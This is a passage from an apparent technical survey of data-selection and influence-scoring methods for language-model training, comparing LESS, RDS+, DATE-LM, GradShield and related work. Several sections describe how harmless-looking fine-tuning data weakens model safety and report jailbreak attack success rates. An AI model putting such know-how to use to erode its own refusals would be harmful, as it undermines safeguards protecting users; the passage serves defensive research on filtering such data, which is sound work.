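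The loss of quality almost disappeared when Coalson and colleagues applied the penalty while training existing models further. Perplexity rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity still fell by a factor of about four to eight. This further training used web text, and no equivalent has been published for further training on instruction–response pairs. Small models can score data for larger ones. Scoring a billion tokens on one H100 GPU took 145 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model, and 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other reductions in computation.

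### DATE-LM: detection when refusals resemble unsafe data

Most tests of detection mix bad examples into data that looks nothing like them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares influence scores with simpler methods at filtering unsafe data, selecting training data, and tracing facts to their source. It makes the detection task more realistic by adding safe refusals.

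To test filtering, Jiao and colleagues add 66 to 97 unsafe examples from one of three datasets (ToxicChat, XSTest-Response or JailbreakBench) to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Each method ranks every example in the mixture by its similarity to, or influence on, 10 to 30 other unsafe examples. A harder version also adds 66 to 121 examples in which the response refuses an unsafe request. Developers include such refusals because they make models safer, so a filter should keep them.

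The benchmark measures detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores below 0.01 here because unsafe examples are rare. The table gives averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
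| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| LESS, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| DataInf, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.552 | 0.304 |

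Adding about a hundred refusals hardly affects WildGuard and Llama Guard, but it sharply lowers the scores of representation similarity and of all the influence methods in the table. Jiao and colleagues examined each method's 100 highest-ranked examples and found that the influence methods had misclassified many refusals as unsafe data. A refusal responds to the same request as an unsafe response and often uses much of the same vocabulary. A developer who deleted these examples would remove the data that teaches the model to refuse.

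LESS on the 8B model drops from 0.767 to 0.114 on JailbreakBench, which accounts for most of the fall in its average, but rises from 0.615 to 0.744 on XSTest-Response. Adding good examples can't improve a fixed ranking, so the rise presumably comes from the model, whose fine-tuning data also changed. WildGuard may have some advantage on XSTest-Response because the same researchers released both.

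The choice of queries matters even more than the refusals. When Jiao and colleagues replaced the unsafe examples in the query set with the model's own unsafe responses, the AUPRC of LESS on XSTest-Response fell from 0.724 to 0.006 for Pythia-1B, no better than random. Pan and colleagues had the same problem with long responses. They attribute it to the many ordinary tokens in an unsafe answer, whose gradients outweigh those of the few unsafe tokens.

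Curvature doesn't help much in this test. EK-FAC and DataInf improve on plain dot products in most cases, but cosine similarity does better than both without using a Hessian. In this setup, LESS took nine hours on the 8B model with an A6000 GPU, and neither curvature method ran on that model.

### Does removing the flagged examples make the model safer?

For each of four methods, Jiao and colleagues also removed the 30 examples it ranked highest and retrained the models, but only in the version without refusals. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which is the share of the model's answers to unsafe prompts that a judge model gave the worst possible safety rating.

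| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| 30 removed by representation similarity | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

Across three models and three datasets, filtering with LESS gives the lowest attack success rate of the four methods in all nine cases, and a lower rate than the unfiltered data in eight. This is the benchmark's best evidence for influence scores, because LESS achieved it despite being worse than WildGuard at detecting unsafe examples in most of these cases. LESS may pick the unsafe examples that affect the model most.

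The individual numbers are noisy, though. On ToxicChat, removing 30 of the 97 unsafe examples produced a safer model than removing all 97. Representation similarity identified JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly, yet removing 30 of them apparently made the model less safe. The reported rates are consistent with only 10 test prompts for XSTest-Response and 30 for each of the others, with five answers per prompt. Without a retraining check that includes refusals, we also don't know how much harm the false alarms would do.

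### The benchmark's selection results

DATE-LM uses some of the same methods to select training data. Jiao and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from an unfiltered version of the Tulu 3 data, selected 10,000 for each target task, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them with LoRA. The last column gives the compute relative to random selection.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
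| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 (shared words) | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Representation similarity, last token | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| Representation similarity, all tokens (RDS+) | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

LESS does not beat random selection on any of the three tasks, although it uses eleven times the compute. On MMLU and GSM8K, the difference between LESS and random selection is well within the variation between random subsets, whose MMLU scores ranged from 59.4 to 60.9. RDS+ is clearly better than random on MMLU, slightly better on BBH and no better on GSM8K.

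Jiao and colleagues gave LESS only one checkpoint, to make the comparison with the other methods fair. LESS did worse with one checkpoint than with four in the ablations by Xia and colleagues, so the full method might have slightly outperformed random selection here. It would probably still have scored below RDS+ on MMLU.

The results were similar for selecting pretraining data. For a 1-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine raised the average score on seven tests from 49.8 to 50.3, the same as BM25. A classifier that rates how educational a text is reached 50.6 with about a tenth of the compute.

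Influence scores did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in some training examples, such as Microsoft with Google, then searched for the examples that caused the model's false answers. With the 8B model, the first 50 results for gradient cosine contained 63% of the relevant examples, compared with 31% for BM25, which matches words. Representation similarity also reached 63%, and LESS reached 49%, so influence scores beat word matching but not all methods that need less compute.

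### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

Instruction data can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests even when no example contains anything harmful. Wang and colleagues point out in their work on risk scoring that such examples can pass a toxicity detector. A score that measures an example's effect on the model should, in principle, be better at finding them.

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores examples by their effect on a simple measure of safety instead of a query loss. When a safe model answers a dangerous request, it is more likely to begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", than with "Sure". The measure is the model's raw score for "I" minus its raw score for "Sure". An example counts as harmful if a training step on it would reduce this difference. Hu and colleagues compute the effect once for each example, on the model before fine-tuning,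 and need only one dangerous request. They avoid the Hessian partly because, citing Li and colleagues (2024), they consider influence functions hard to apply to large language models.

Their cut-off adapts to the data.

1. Fine-tune on everything and run a safety test. If the model passes, keep all the data.
2. If it fails, fit one bell curve and then two to the distribution of scores. If two fit much better, the dataset probably contains a separate harmful group, and the fitted curves determine the cut-off.
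3. Remove the examples beyond the cut-off, fine-tune again and repeat the test. If the model is still unsafe, remove more. If it has become too weak at its task, remove fewer.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples.

| Filter | Attack success, openly harmful data | Attack success, harmless-looking data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 75% |
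| OpenAI Moderation | 75% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 1% |

Llama Guard nearly matches GradShield when the harm is visible in the text and does much worse when it isn't. But about 9% of the data was harmful, and the harmful examples that looked harmless were all of one type, which makes them easier to see as a separate group. A handful of varied examples in a large dataset would hardly change the distribution of scores. GradShield also needs more rounds of filtering when a larger share of the data is harmful. With half the data harmful, the attack success rate was 26% after the first cut-off and 1% after the second. With 90% harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

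In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in the Tulu 3 instruction-tuning dataset by comparing their gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, which served as queries. They used gradients from only the last four transformer blocks of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and did not correct for curvature. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe responses and trained four larger models on the rest. The table gives the success rate, averaged over three training runs, of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a dangerous request.

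| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The gradient filter worked best for every model, including those from different families than the model that produced the scores. It also lowered the success rate of a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over a conversation, by three to seven points. Scores on general ability stayed mostly the same. The judge rated each example's content for safety, so its weak results suggest that much of the damaging data looks harmless.

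The benefit depends on how much data is removed. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% to 35.0% with 5% of the data removed, 33.7% with 10% and 30.3% with 20%, but rose to 39.0% with 40%. The judge's filter did best with 10% removed, when the rate was 35.0%. A developer can find the turning point only by training and testing models at several cut-offs.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the filter also removes safety training data. It removed 39% and 41% of the two large subsets that teach models to handle harmful requests, about twice the overall rate, and one published example of a removed response is a plain refusal. The same confusion occurred in DATE-LM. Removing 20% of the data still made the models safer overall, so imprecise detection can still be useful. Exempting those subsets from the filter might work better.

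Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the removed examples. Among maths problems solved with Python, examples with crashed code were 1.7 times as common in the removed data as in the rest. The researchers call such patterns suggestive and haven't tested whether removing only these examples would help.

Influence scores could help explain some harm after training, but they may not identify the examples responsible beforehand. Earlier work showed that fine-tuning on code with security flaws can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. Reddy and colleagues used harmful responses from two such models as queries and tried to separate 6,000 insecure code examples from 6,000 similar secure ones. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time with the fine-tuned Mistral model and 60.4% of the time with the fine-tuned Qwen model. With the original models,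 the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The queries also have to suit the model. When Mistral's harmful responses were used as queries, scores from the fine-tuned Qwen model ranked the insecure example higher only 24.7% of the time.

Even a perfect ranking might not prevent all the damage, because some of it may come from fine-tuning itself. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on the 100 harmless examples with the least gradient conflict. This did less damage than fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples, but attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

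## Whether selected data beats random and cheaper selection

Random selection takes no compute, so scoring a pool is worthwhile only if training on the selected examples produces a better model than spending the same total compute on random data. A fair test therefore counts the compute spent on scoring and gives every method the same pool, budget and training settings.

The test also needs an untuned baseline, because instruction tuning can lower a task score, as it did for Mistral 7B on MMLU in the LESS experiments. It needs several random draws as well, because scores can vary widely between them. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, three models trained on random sets of 1,000 examples averaged 38.9% on GSM8K, but one scored 52.9% and the other two averaged about 32%. The best selection method in that paper averaged 55.3%, so comparing it with a single random draw could have shown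 an advantage of about 2 points or more than 20.

### Scoring compute, measured in training runs

Ivison and colleagues estimate compute with a common rule of thumb. For a model with $N$ parameters, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, and a training step, which adds a backward pass, takes about $6N$. Suppose all examples have the same length, the pool has $P$ examples, and the developer trains on $D$ of them for $e$ epochs. Scoring the pool with one forward pass then takes as much compute as

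$$\frac{P}{3eD}$$

training runs on the selected set. Scoring it with gradients at $c$ checkpoints takes as much as $cP/(eD)$ runs. The table uses two epochs and three checkpoints, as in Ivison and colleagues' estimates.

| Pool | Examples selected | Forward-pass scoring | Gradient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 runs | 30 runs |
| 5.8 million | 10,000 | 97 runs | 870 runs |
| 5.8 million | 326,000 | 3.0 runs | 27 runs |
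| 5.8 million | 2.5 million | 0.4 runs | 3.5 runs |

Scoring takes the most compute relative to training when a developer picks a small set from a large pool, which is also when the developer has the most freedom to choose good examples. These figures leave out the warmup for LESS and assume a single target task. A developer who stores the hidden states or gradients can reuse them for further tasks.

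Yin and Rush (2024) studied this trade-off directly in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*. According to Ivison and colleagues, Yin and Rush found that common selection methods did worse than random selection once the scoring compute was included. Their setup made scoring relatively compute-intensive. They trained for a single epoch, which doubles every figure in the table compared with two epochs, and they considered one task at a time, so the scoring compute could not be shared across tasks. They also used a fairly small pool, which takes less compute to score but contains fewer examples worth finding.

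### RDS+ and the test on millions of examples

RDS+, the method that did best in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, needs only forward passes. It ranks examples by how similar their hidden states are to those of the queries.

1. Run each pool example, instruction and response together, through the model before any tuning. Record the last layer's hidden state $h_i$ at every token.
2. Average these vectors with more weight on later tokens: $\sum_i w_i h_i$, where $w_i = i/(1 + 2 + \dots + L)$ for an example of $L$ tokens.
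3. Do the same for each query, and compute the cosine similarity between every query and every pool example.
4. Select examples by round-robin until the budget runs out.

In a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens get more weight because each hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so later states contain information about more of the example.

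Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and fully fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them. "Codex" in the table is a set of 148 Python programming problems, and a problem counts as solved if any of the model's ten attempts works. Balanced random selection draws equally from each source dataset. IFD (instruction-following difficulty) selects examples whose response is hard to predict even when the model sees the instruction. "Medium perplexity" selects examples whose loss is in the middle of the range.

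| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool | MMLU | TyDiQA | SQuAD | BBH | GSM8K | Codex | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 52.7 | 83.5 | 41.5 | 17.2 | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 45.4 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 40.7 | 16.6 | 27.9 | 33.2 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 46.9 | 53.6 | 81.6 | 39.7 | 15.5 | 25.7 | 12.9 |
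| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 57.9 | 39.1 | 17.5 | 29.1 | 45.9 |
| Sentence encoder (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 52.4 | 88.3 | 42.4 | 20.2 | 27.7 | 16.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | 46.7 | 57.5 | 84.7 | 41.8 | 21.5 | 19.6 | 37.9 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 52.3 | 88.2 | 42.7 | 20.9 | 31.8 | 42.3 |

The scores for single tasks come from the smaller pool, where LESS beat both kinds of random selection on every task except Codex, on which it was more than seven points worse. Codex also accounts for most of RDS+'s lead over LESS, which shrinks from 2.2 points to about half a point without it. Only the random results are averages of three runs, and with 148 problems the Codex scores are probably noisy.

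RDS+ had another small advantage, because Ivison and colleagues chose its weighting by comparing five variants on the same tasks and pool. Equal weights averaged 45.8, the last token alone 45.4, the response alone 45.1 and the instruction alone 43.2. Four of the five variants beat LESS, so this choice doesn't explain why RDS+ ranked higher. A method similar to the last-token variant did worse than random selection in the original LESS experiments, but those used a different pool and selection rule.

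RDS+ did better with the larger pool, where its average rose by 4.1 points, mostly because of gains on GSM8K (20.9 to 33.9) and AlpacaEval (42.3 to 53.5). A pool 29 times as large presumably contains many more close matches for those queries. Random selection can't benefit from this, since the smaller pool is a random sample of the larger one. IFD and the perplexity methods got worse, perhaps because a larger pool has more extreme examples, which are often noise. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the larger pool, which would have required computing 17 million gradients.

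### One training set for several tasks

Developers usually want one model that does well on many tasks. Ivison and colleagues also selected training sets that were each meant for all seven tasks, matching the size of the human-curated mixes used to train Tulu 2 and Tulu 3. The table shows average scores.

| Training set | Llama 2 7B, 326,000 from 5.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B, 939,000 from 4.8 million |
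|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Balanced random | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Human-curated mix | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+ with Arena Hard queries | 50.4 | 67.3 |

RDS+ had the highest average in both comparisons, but its lead over balanced random selection fell from 3.4 points with the older model and pool to 1.4 with the newer ones. Its lead over the curated Tulu 2 mix came from GSM8K, where it scored 35.2 against 22.7, while the curated mix was slightly better on average across the other six tasks. In the Tulu 3 comparison, even random selection beat the curated mix on these seven tasks, although its curators had a wider range of uses in mind.

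The last row shows results for queries that don't come from the target tasks. They come from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. Using these queries worked nearly as well as using task examples for Llama 2 7B, but Llama 3.1 8B lost almost nine points, with its SQuAD score falling from 90.2 to 66.3. A general-purpose query set can evidently hurt performance, so a developer who uses one still needs to test the model on the tasks that matter.

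RDS+ beat balanced random selection at every budget Ivison and colleagues tried on the larger Tulu 2 pool. When they counted the scoring compute, it was worthwhile only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more. Scoring the pool takes as much compute as training on about a million random examples, however few examples the developer then selects. (Their formula puts this figure at nearly two million because it includes an extra factor of two that a single forward pass wouldn't need, so it may overstate the compute RDS+ requires.) A model trained on 326,000 selected examples did about as well as one trained on the whole pool, for roughly 40% of the compute by the same formula. With more than a million selected examples, it did better than the model trained on the whole pool.

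A newer paper, *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found no advantage for RDS+. The test used a 16-billion-parameter model from Ant Group and its accompanying 2 million instruction examples, with results averaged over four benchmarks and five runs.

| Training set | 70,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.58 | 82.55 |
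| RDS+ | 82.60 | 82.28 |
| Whitened hidden states | 83.96 | 83.86 |
| All 2 million examples | 83.25 | 83.25 |

Whitening, which TAROT applies to gradients, prevents a few directions shared by most examples from dominating the cosine similarity. Shu and colleagues found other evidence of redundancy in the hidden states. Replacing every entry of the pool vectors with its sign, +1 or −1, left the GSM8K score almost unchanged (87.72, compared with 87.64). The gain from whitening may be somewhat inflated, because they describe matching pool examples to test examples instead of a separate query set. This doesn't weaken the finding that RDS+ and random selection nearly tied, since access to the test examples could only have helped RDS+. The pool may explain the tie, because a company's own instruction data has presumably been carefully filtered already, which makes a random sample of it harder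 to beat.

### Gradients predict query loss better than task scores

Nayak and colleagues separated the choice of how to represent examples from the choice of rule for turning similarities into a training set, which most earlier comparisons had mixed together. They compared LESS gradients, RDS+ hidden states and the GTR sentence encoder on about 198,000 examples from the same Tulu 2 sample that Ivison and colleagues used. The tasks were BBH, Codex, GSM8K, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They left out MMLU and SQuAD because scores on them hardly vary any more.

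Their first experiment checked whether examples closer to the query set are in fact more helpful.

1. Order the whole pool by round-robin selection, from the examples closest to the queries to the most distant.
2. Split this order into ten equal parts, or deciles.
3. Train Llama 2 7B on the first 500 examples of each decile.
4. Measure the query loss and the task score of each of the ten models.

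With LESS gradients, the query loss rose steadily with distance on all five tasks, and the closest decile gave the lowest loss on each. Distance predicted the loss poorly with the other two representations, RDS+ and the sentence encoder. The most distant decile gave the lowest loss for RDS+ on BBH and for the sentence encoder on MMLU-Pro. This fits how LESS works, since a gradient describes how training on an example changes the loss, while a hidden state describes the example's content.

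Task scores were less predictable. For LESS, they fell with distance on four of the five tasks, but the sentence encoder's closest decile usually gave better scores than that of LESS. The loss measures how well a model predicts one particular response word by word, while a task score usually depends only on the final answer. A model can therefore give more correct answers without getting better at reproducing the wording of the query responses. When Nayak and colleagues divided the closest decile into ten smaller parts, LESS still ranked them correctly by query loss, but the task scores differed little, so precise ranking at the top of the list apparently brings little practical benefit.

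Each representation was then used to select between 500 and 10,000 examples by round-robin, and three models were trained per setting. LESS had the lowest query loss on every task and the best task scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K at every budget. On Codex, random selection was competitive at the larger budgets. In general, targeted selection helped most with small budgets, and random selection caught up as budgets grew.

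Nayak and colleagues repeated the tests with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. LESS still did best on most tasks, but for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, distance no longer predicted the scores on BBH and Codex well. On MMLU-Pro, every tuned version of Qwen3 4B scored below the untuned model, which a comparison of the selection methods alone would not have shown.

They also replaced the pool with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, the newer instruction data used to train Olmo 3. LESS distances still tracked query loss closely, but RDS+ and the sentence encoder now matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K. LESS kept its lead only on TyDiQA, and random selection was again competitive at larger budgets. So the abstract's claim that gradient similarity "consistently predicts performance" holds much better for query loss than for task scores.

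### Selection rules and the shrinking advantage over random data

Nayak and colleagues also compared selection rules while keeping the LESS gradients fixed. On the Tulu 2 pool, round-robin gave the best task scores at small budgets. Two of the optimal-transport rules, unbalanced transport and the nearest-neighbour version that reduces near-duplicates, did better at larger budgets. Unbalanced transport also had the lowest query loss on three of the five tasks.

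The maximum rule did worst on three of the five tasks, probably because it favours examples close to only a few queries. LESS originally used a version of this rule, so some of its weak results in later comparisons may come from the rule instead of the gradients. On the Dolci pool, no rule was consistently better than the others.

To explain why the advantage over random selection shrinks, Nayak and colleagues derive an upper limit on it. Let $S^*$ be the set of $B$ examples closest to the query set $Q$, let $D$ be the pool, and let $W$ be the optimal-transport distance between two sets. With high probability, the test loss after training on a random set exceeds the test loss after training on $S^*$ by at most

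$$C\left[W(D,Q) + W(S^*,Q) + \Delta\left(C_d B^{-1/d} + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2B)}\right)\right],$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two pool examples, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\delta$ sets the probability of failure, and $C$ and $C_d$ are constants.

The argument has two steps. First, under suitable assumptions, training on similar datasets gives similar models, so the difference in test loss is at most a constant times the distance between the datasets. Second, by the triangle inequality, the distance from the random set to $S^*$ is at most the sum of the distances from the random set to the pool, from the pool to the queries, and from the queries to $S^*$. The last term of the formula, which contains $\Delta$, describes the first of these distances, which shrinks as the random sample grows because a larger sample resembles the pool more closely.

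The formula gives only a rough explanation of the experiments. Like the bound described earlier, it assumes convexity, which language models don't satisfy. The distance from the pool to the queries doesn't shrink as the budget grows, so the limit never reaches zero, although the real advantage must disappear once the budget covers the whole pool. The part with $B^{-1/d}$ also shrinks slowly in high dimensions. LESS vectors have 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples reduces $B^{-1/d}$ by only 0.04%. If the gradients actually vary in only about ten directions, the reduction is 26%. A simpler explanation is that with a larger budget, the method selects examples further down its ranking, so the selected set comes to resemble the rest of the pool.

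### Why the two studies rank the methods differently

Ivison and colleagues found RDS+ better than LESS, while Nayak and colleagues mostly found the reverse with the same model and training settings and nearly the same data. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. In Ivison and colleagues' results, RDS+ beat LESS by 3.5 points on SQuAD and 4.4 on AlpacaEval, but Nayak and colleagues used neither task. On BBH, GSM8K and TyDiQA, which both studies used, Ivison and colleagues' scores average 40.3 for LESS and 38.6 for RDS+. The other shared task is Codex, where the very low score for LESS came from a single run.

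The length of the selected examples may also matter. Nayak and colleagues found that LESS chose shorter examples than RDS+ for every task, and they suspect that longer examples help at larger budgets. Ivison and colleagues compared the methods only at 10,000 examples, the largest budget Nayak and colleagues used. Longer training responses could also help on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares open-ended answers.

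The pool explains the more recent results. LESS lost most of its advantage on Dolci, and in the DATE-LM benchmark, a simplified version of LESS with one checkpoint did no better than random selection on Tulu 3 data. So LESS has an advantage for some tasks, especially TyDiQA, with small budgets and older pools. The advantage of RDS+ is that developers can run it on millions of examples, the scale at which Ivison and colleagues measured its largest gains. No published experiment has compared the two at that scale.

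### Scoring with a smaller model

If a small model can score the data for a large one, scoring compute falls roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with 135 million parameters has about one-fiftieth as many as Llama 2 7B, so gradient scoring to select 10,000 examples from 200,000 would take as much compute as 0.6 training runs instead of 30.

Nayak and colleagues tested this with four scoring models. Training sets selected using gradients from SmolLM-135M or SmolLM2-135M matched or beat random selection on all five tasks, and sometimes beat sets selected using Llama 2 7B's own gradients. Pythia-160M, which is about the same size, did no better than random selection on several tasks. More pretraining doesn't reliably help either, since SmolLM2 was trained on over three times as many tokens as SmolLM but was better only on some tasks. Developers therefore can't yet reliably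 predict which small model will work, and checking one against a random baseline uses some of the compute it was meant to save.

Ivison and colleagues had similar results with RDS+. They used eight models to select data from a pool of 100,000 examples, then trained eight models on each selection. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's selections gave an average score of 61.9, compared with 63.0 for Llama 2 7B, the best selector, and 62.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 2 13B was the worst, at 60.5. Scoring with Qwen 2.5 1.5B instead of Llama 2 7B takes about a fifth of the compute and lowers the average by about one point. Using a larger selector, or the same model for selection and training, did not reliably improve the scores.

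A developer can also compress the large target model into a small one. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this with IProX, a two-stage method designed to preserve the target model's influence scores.

1. Replace each weight matrix $W$ with a product of two thinner matrices. Ordinary compression minimizes the error in $W$ itself. IProX gives more weight to errors in directions where the layer's inputs are large and the loss is sensitive to its outputs, because those errors change the gradients most.
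2. Train the compressed model briefly so that its gradients match those of the original, with a penalty for changing its output probabilities.

Both stages together use 1% of the candidate data. In the experiments, the compressed model then ranked the 15,000 Dolly examples with TracIn, and the target model was trained on the top 5%. The table gives average scores on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA.

| Target model | Scored by the target itself | Scored by a smaller released model | Scored by IProX, mild compression | Scored by IProX, strong compression |
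|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.05 | 47.35 | 48.97 | 47.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.16 | 44.12 | 47.06 | 45.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.69 | 63.81 | 65.32 | 64.18 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.22 | 59.06 | 61.62 | 60.43 |

For Llama 3.2 3B, scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 minutes with the released 1-billion-parameter model, and 43 to 51 minutes with IProX, including the time to build it. Mild compression cut the full model's time by over 40% with almost no loss in the average score. Strong compression saved slightly more time but scored only 0.2 points higher than the released model, which needs no preparation. Strong compression also needs the second stage, since leaving it out lowered the TyDiQA score by about four points.

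Most of the differences between scoring models also come from TyDiQA, while the MMLU scores are nearly the same in every column. The main comparison shows that IProX can replace the target model for scoring, but it doesn't show that TracIn selection from Dolly is worthwhile, because it includes neither random selection nor the untuned models. The size of these differences should also be treated with caution, because IProX sometimes beat the target model's own selection, and there is no obvious reason why a method designed to reproduce the target's scores would improve on them.

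### Reusing old gradients

Gradients change as a model trains, so LESS computes them again at each checkpoint, and a developer who selects new data during a long run has to repeat the whole calculation. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (September 2026) tests how much of this recalculation is necessary. Scores that combined new query gradients with pool gradients stored 40 training steps earlier had a rank correlation of 0.95 to 0.99 with fully updated scores. But the top 10% of the ranking missed 10% to 22% of the examples that an update would have selected. The paper's method, CDIS, updates only the part of the ranking where outdated gradients would change which examples are selected.

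1. Compute and store gradients for the whole pool once.
2. At a later checkpoint, compute new gradients for the small query set and score the pool with the stored ones.
3. Recompute the gradients of the top 30% of the ranking and replace their scores.
4. Fit a straight line from old to new scores on these examples, and use it to adjust the scores of the rest.
5. Select the best examples, with quotas for each data source and range of prompt lengths.

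For selecting the top 10% without quotas, the partial update gave exactly the same examples as a full update in all seven settings tested. An example outside the top 30% would have to rise a long way in 40 steps to reach the top 10%. If the old and new scores of the recomputed examples disagree strongly, the stored gradients are too old and the developer should recompute more of them.

After the first round, the method took 20 minutes per selection round instead of 67 on one A6000 GPU, making it 3.4 times as fast. The first round still needs gradients for the whole pool, so a developer who selects data only once saves no time. Overall, selection is 1.5 times as fast over two rounds and 2.3 times as fast over five. For LESS with four checkpoints, the method needed 1.9 gradients per example instead of 4.

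The researchers then trained Qwen3 4B on 1,000 examples from a pool of 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 Dolly examples, with GSM8K as the target.

| Selection method | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest influence scores, no quotas | 26.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
| Random, with prompt lengths matched to the first row | 32.3% |
| Influence scores with quotas, all gradients updated | 55.3% |
| Influence scores with quotas, 30% updated (CDIS) | 51.0% |

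Without quotas, the method selected only GSM8K problems, nearly all with short prompts, and did much worse than random selection on GSM8K itself. The length-matched baseline suggests that the short prompts explain part of the gap.

With quotas, selection by influence score beat random selection by 16 points, and this gain must come mainly from using the scores within each group. The quotas take half the examples from each source and equal numbers from each length group, which reproduces the make-up of the pool, and a random sample has about the same make-up. In this experiment, the scores were useful for comparing similar examples but misleading for deciding between kinds of data.

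Reusing gradients lowered accuracy by 4.3 points compared with a full update. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.25 points across retraining runs on an identical selection, so this loss is hard to measure precisely, but CDIS was also worse in every repeated comparison. All the scores are below those reported for the untuned model with a few worked examples in its prompt. The paper attributes this to its strict answer matching and to training on chat-formatted examples. No untuned model was tested in the same way, so it is unclear whether any of these training sets improved the model's maths.

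### In-context influence

Another way to avoid gradients is to put a candidate example in the model's prompt and see whether it helps with other examples. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, base their selection method on this idea. It starts from IFD, which they define as

$$\text{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y)},$$

the perplexity of the response $y$ when the model sees the instruction $x$, divided by its perplexity without the instruction. If the instruction lowers the perplexity from 10 to 4, the IFD is 0.4. If adding a candidate example to the prompt lowers the perplexity further, to 3, the IFD falls to 0.3 and the candidate's in-context influence is 0.1.

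To score a candidate, Han and Huang find similar examples in the pool, divide them into groups, and take the most complex one from each group as a test case. They average the candidate's influence on these test cases, giving more weight to those that resemble it least. They then select the highest-scoring candidates, skipping any too similar to one already selected. Because the test cases come from the pool, the score measures general usefulness and doesn't require a query set for a target task. The score differs from influence in the strict sense because the model's parameters never change.

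Han and Huang compare the efficiency of in-context influence mainly with that of NUGGETS, an earlier method that tries each candidate on about 1,000 fixed test cases. Whether it saves compute over LESS depends on the number of test cases. A forward pass over a candidate and a test case together takes about twice the compute of a pass over one example, while a gradient takes about three times as much. The four gradients LESS computes per example therefore take about as much compute as six test cases. With more test cases, in-context influence takes more compute than LESS.

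They selected 10% of two instruction datasets, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each selection, and had a judge model compare the resulting models' answers with those of models trained on all the data. A score of 1 means a tie.

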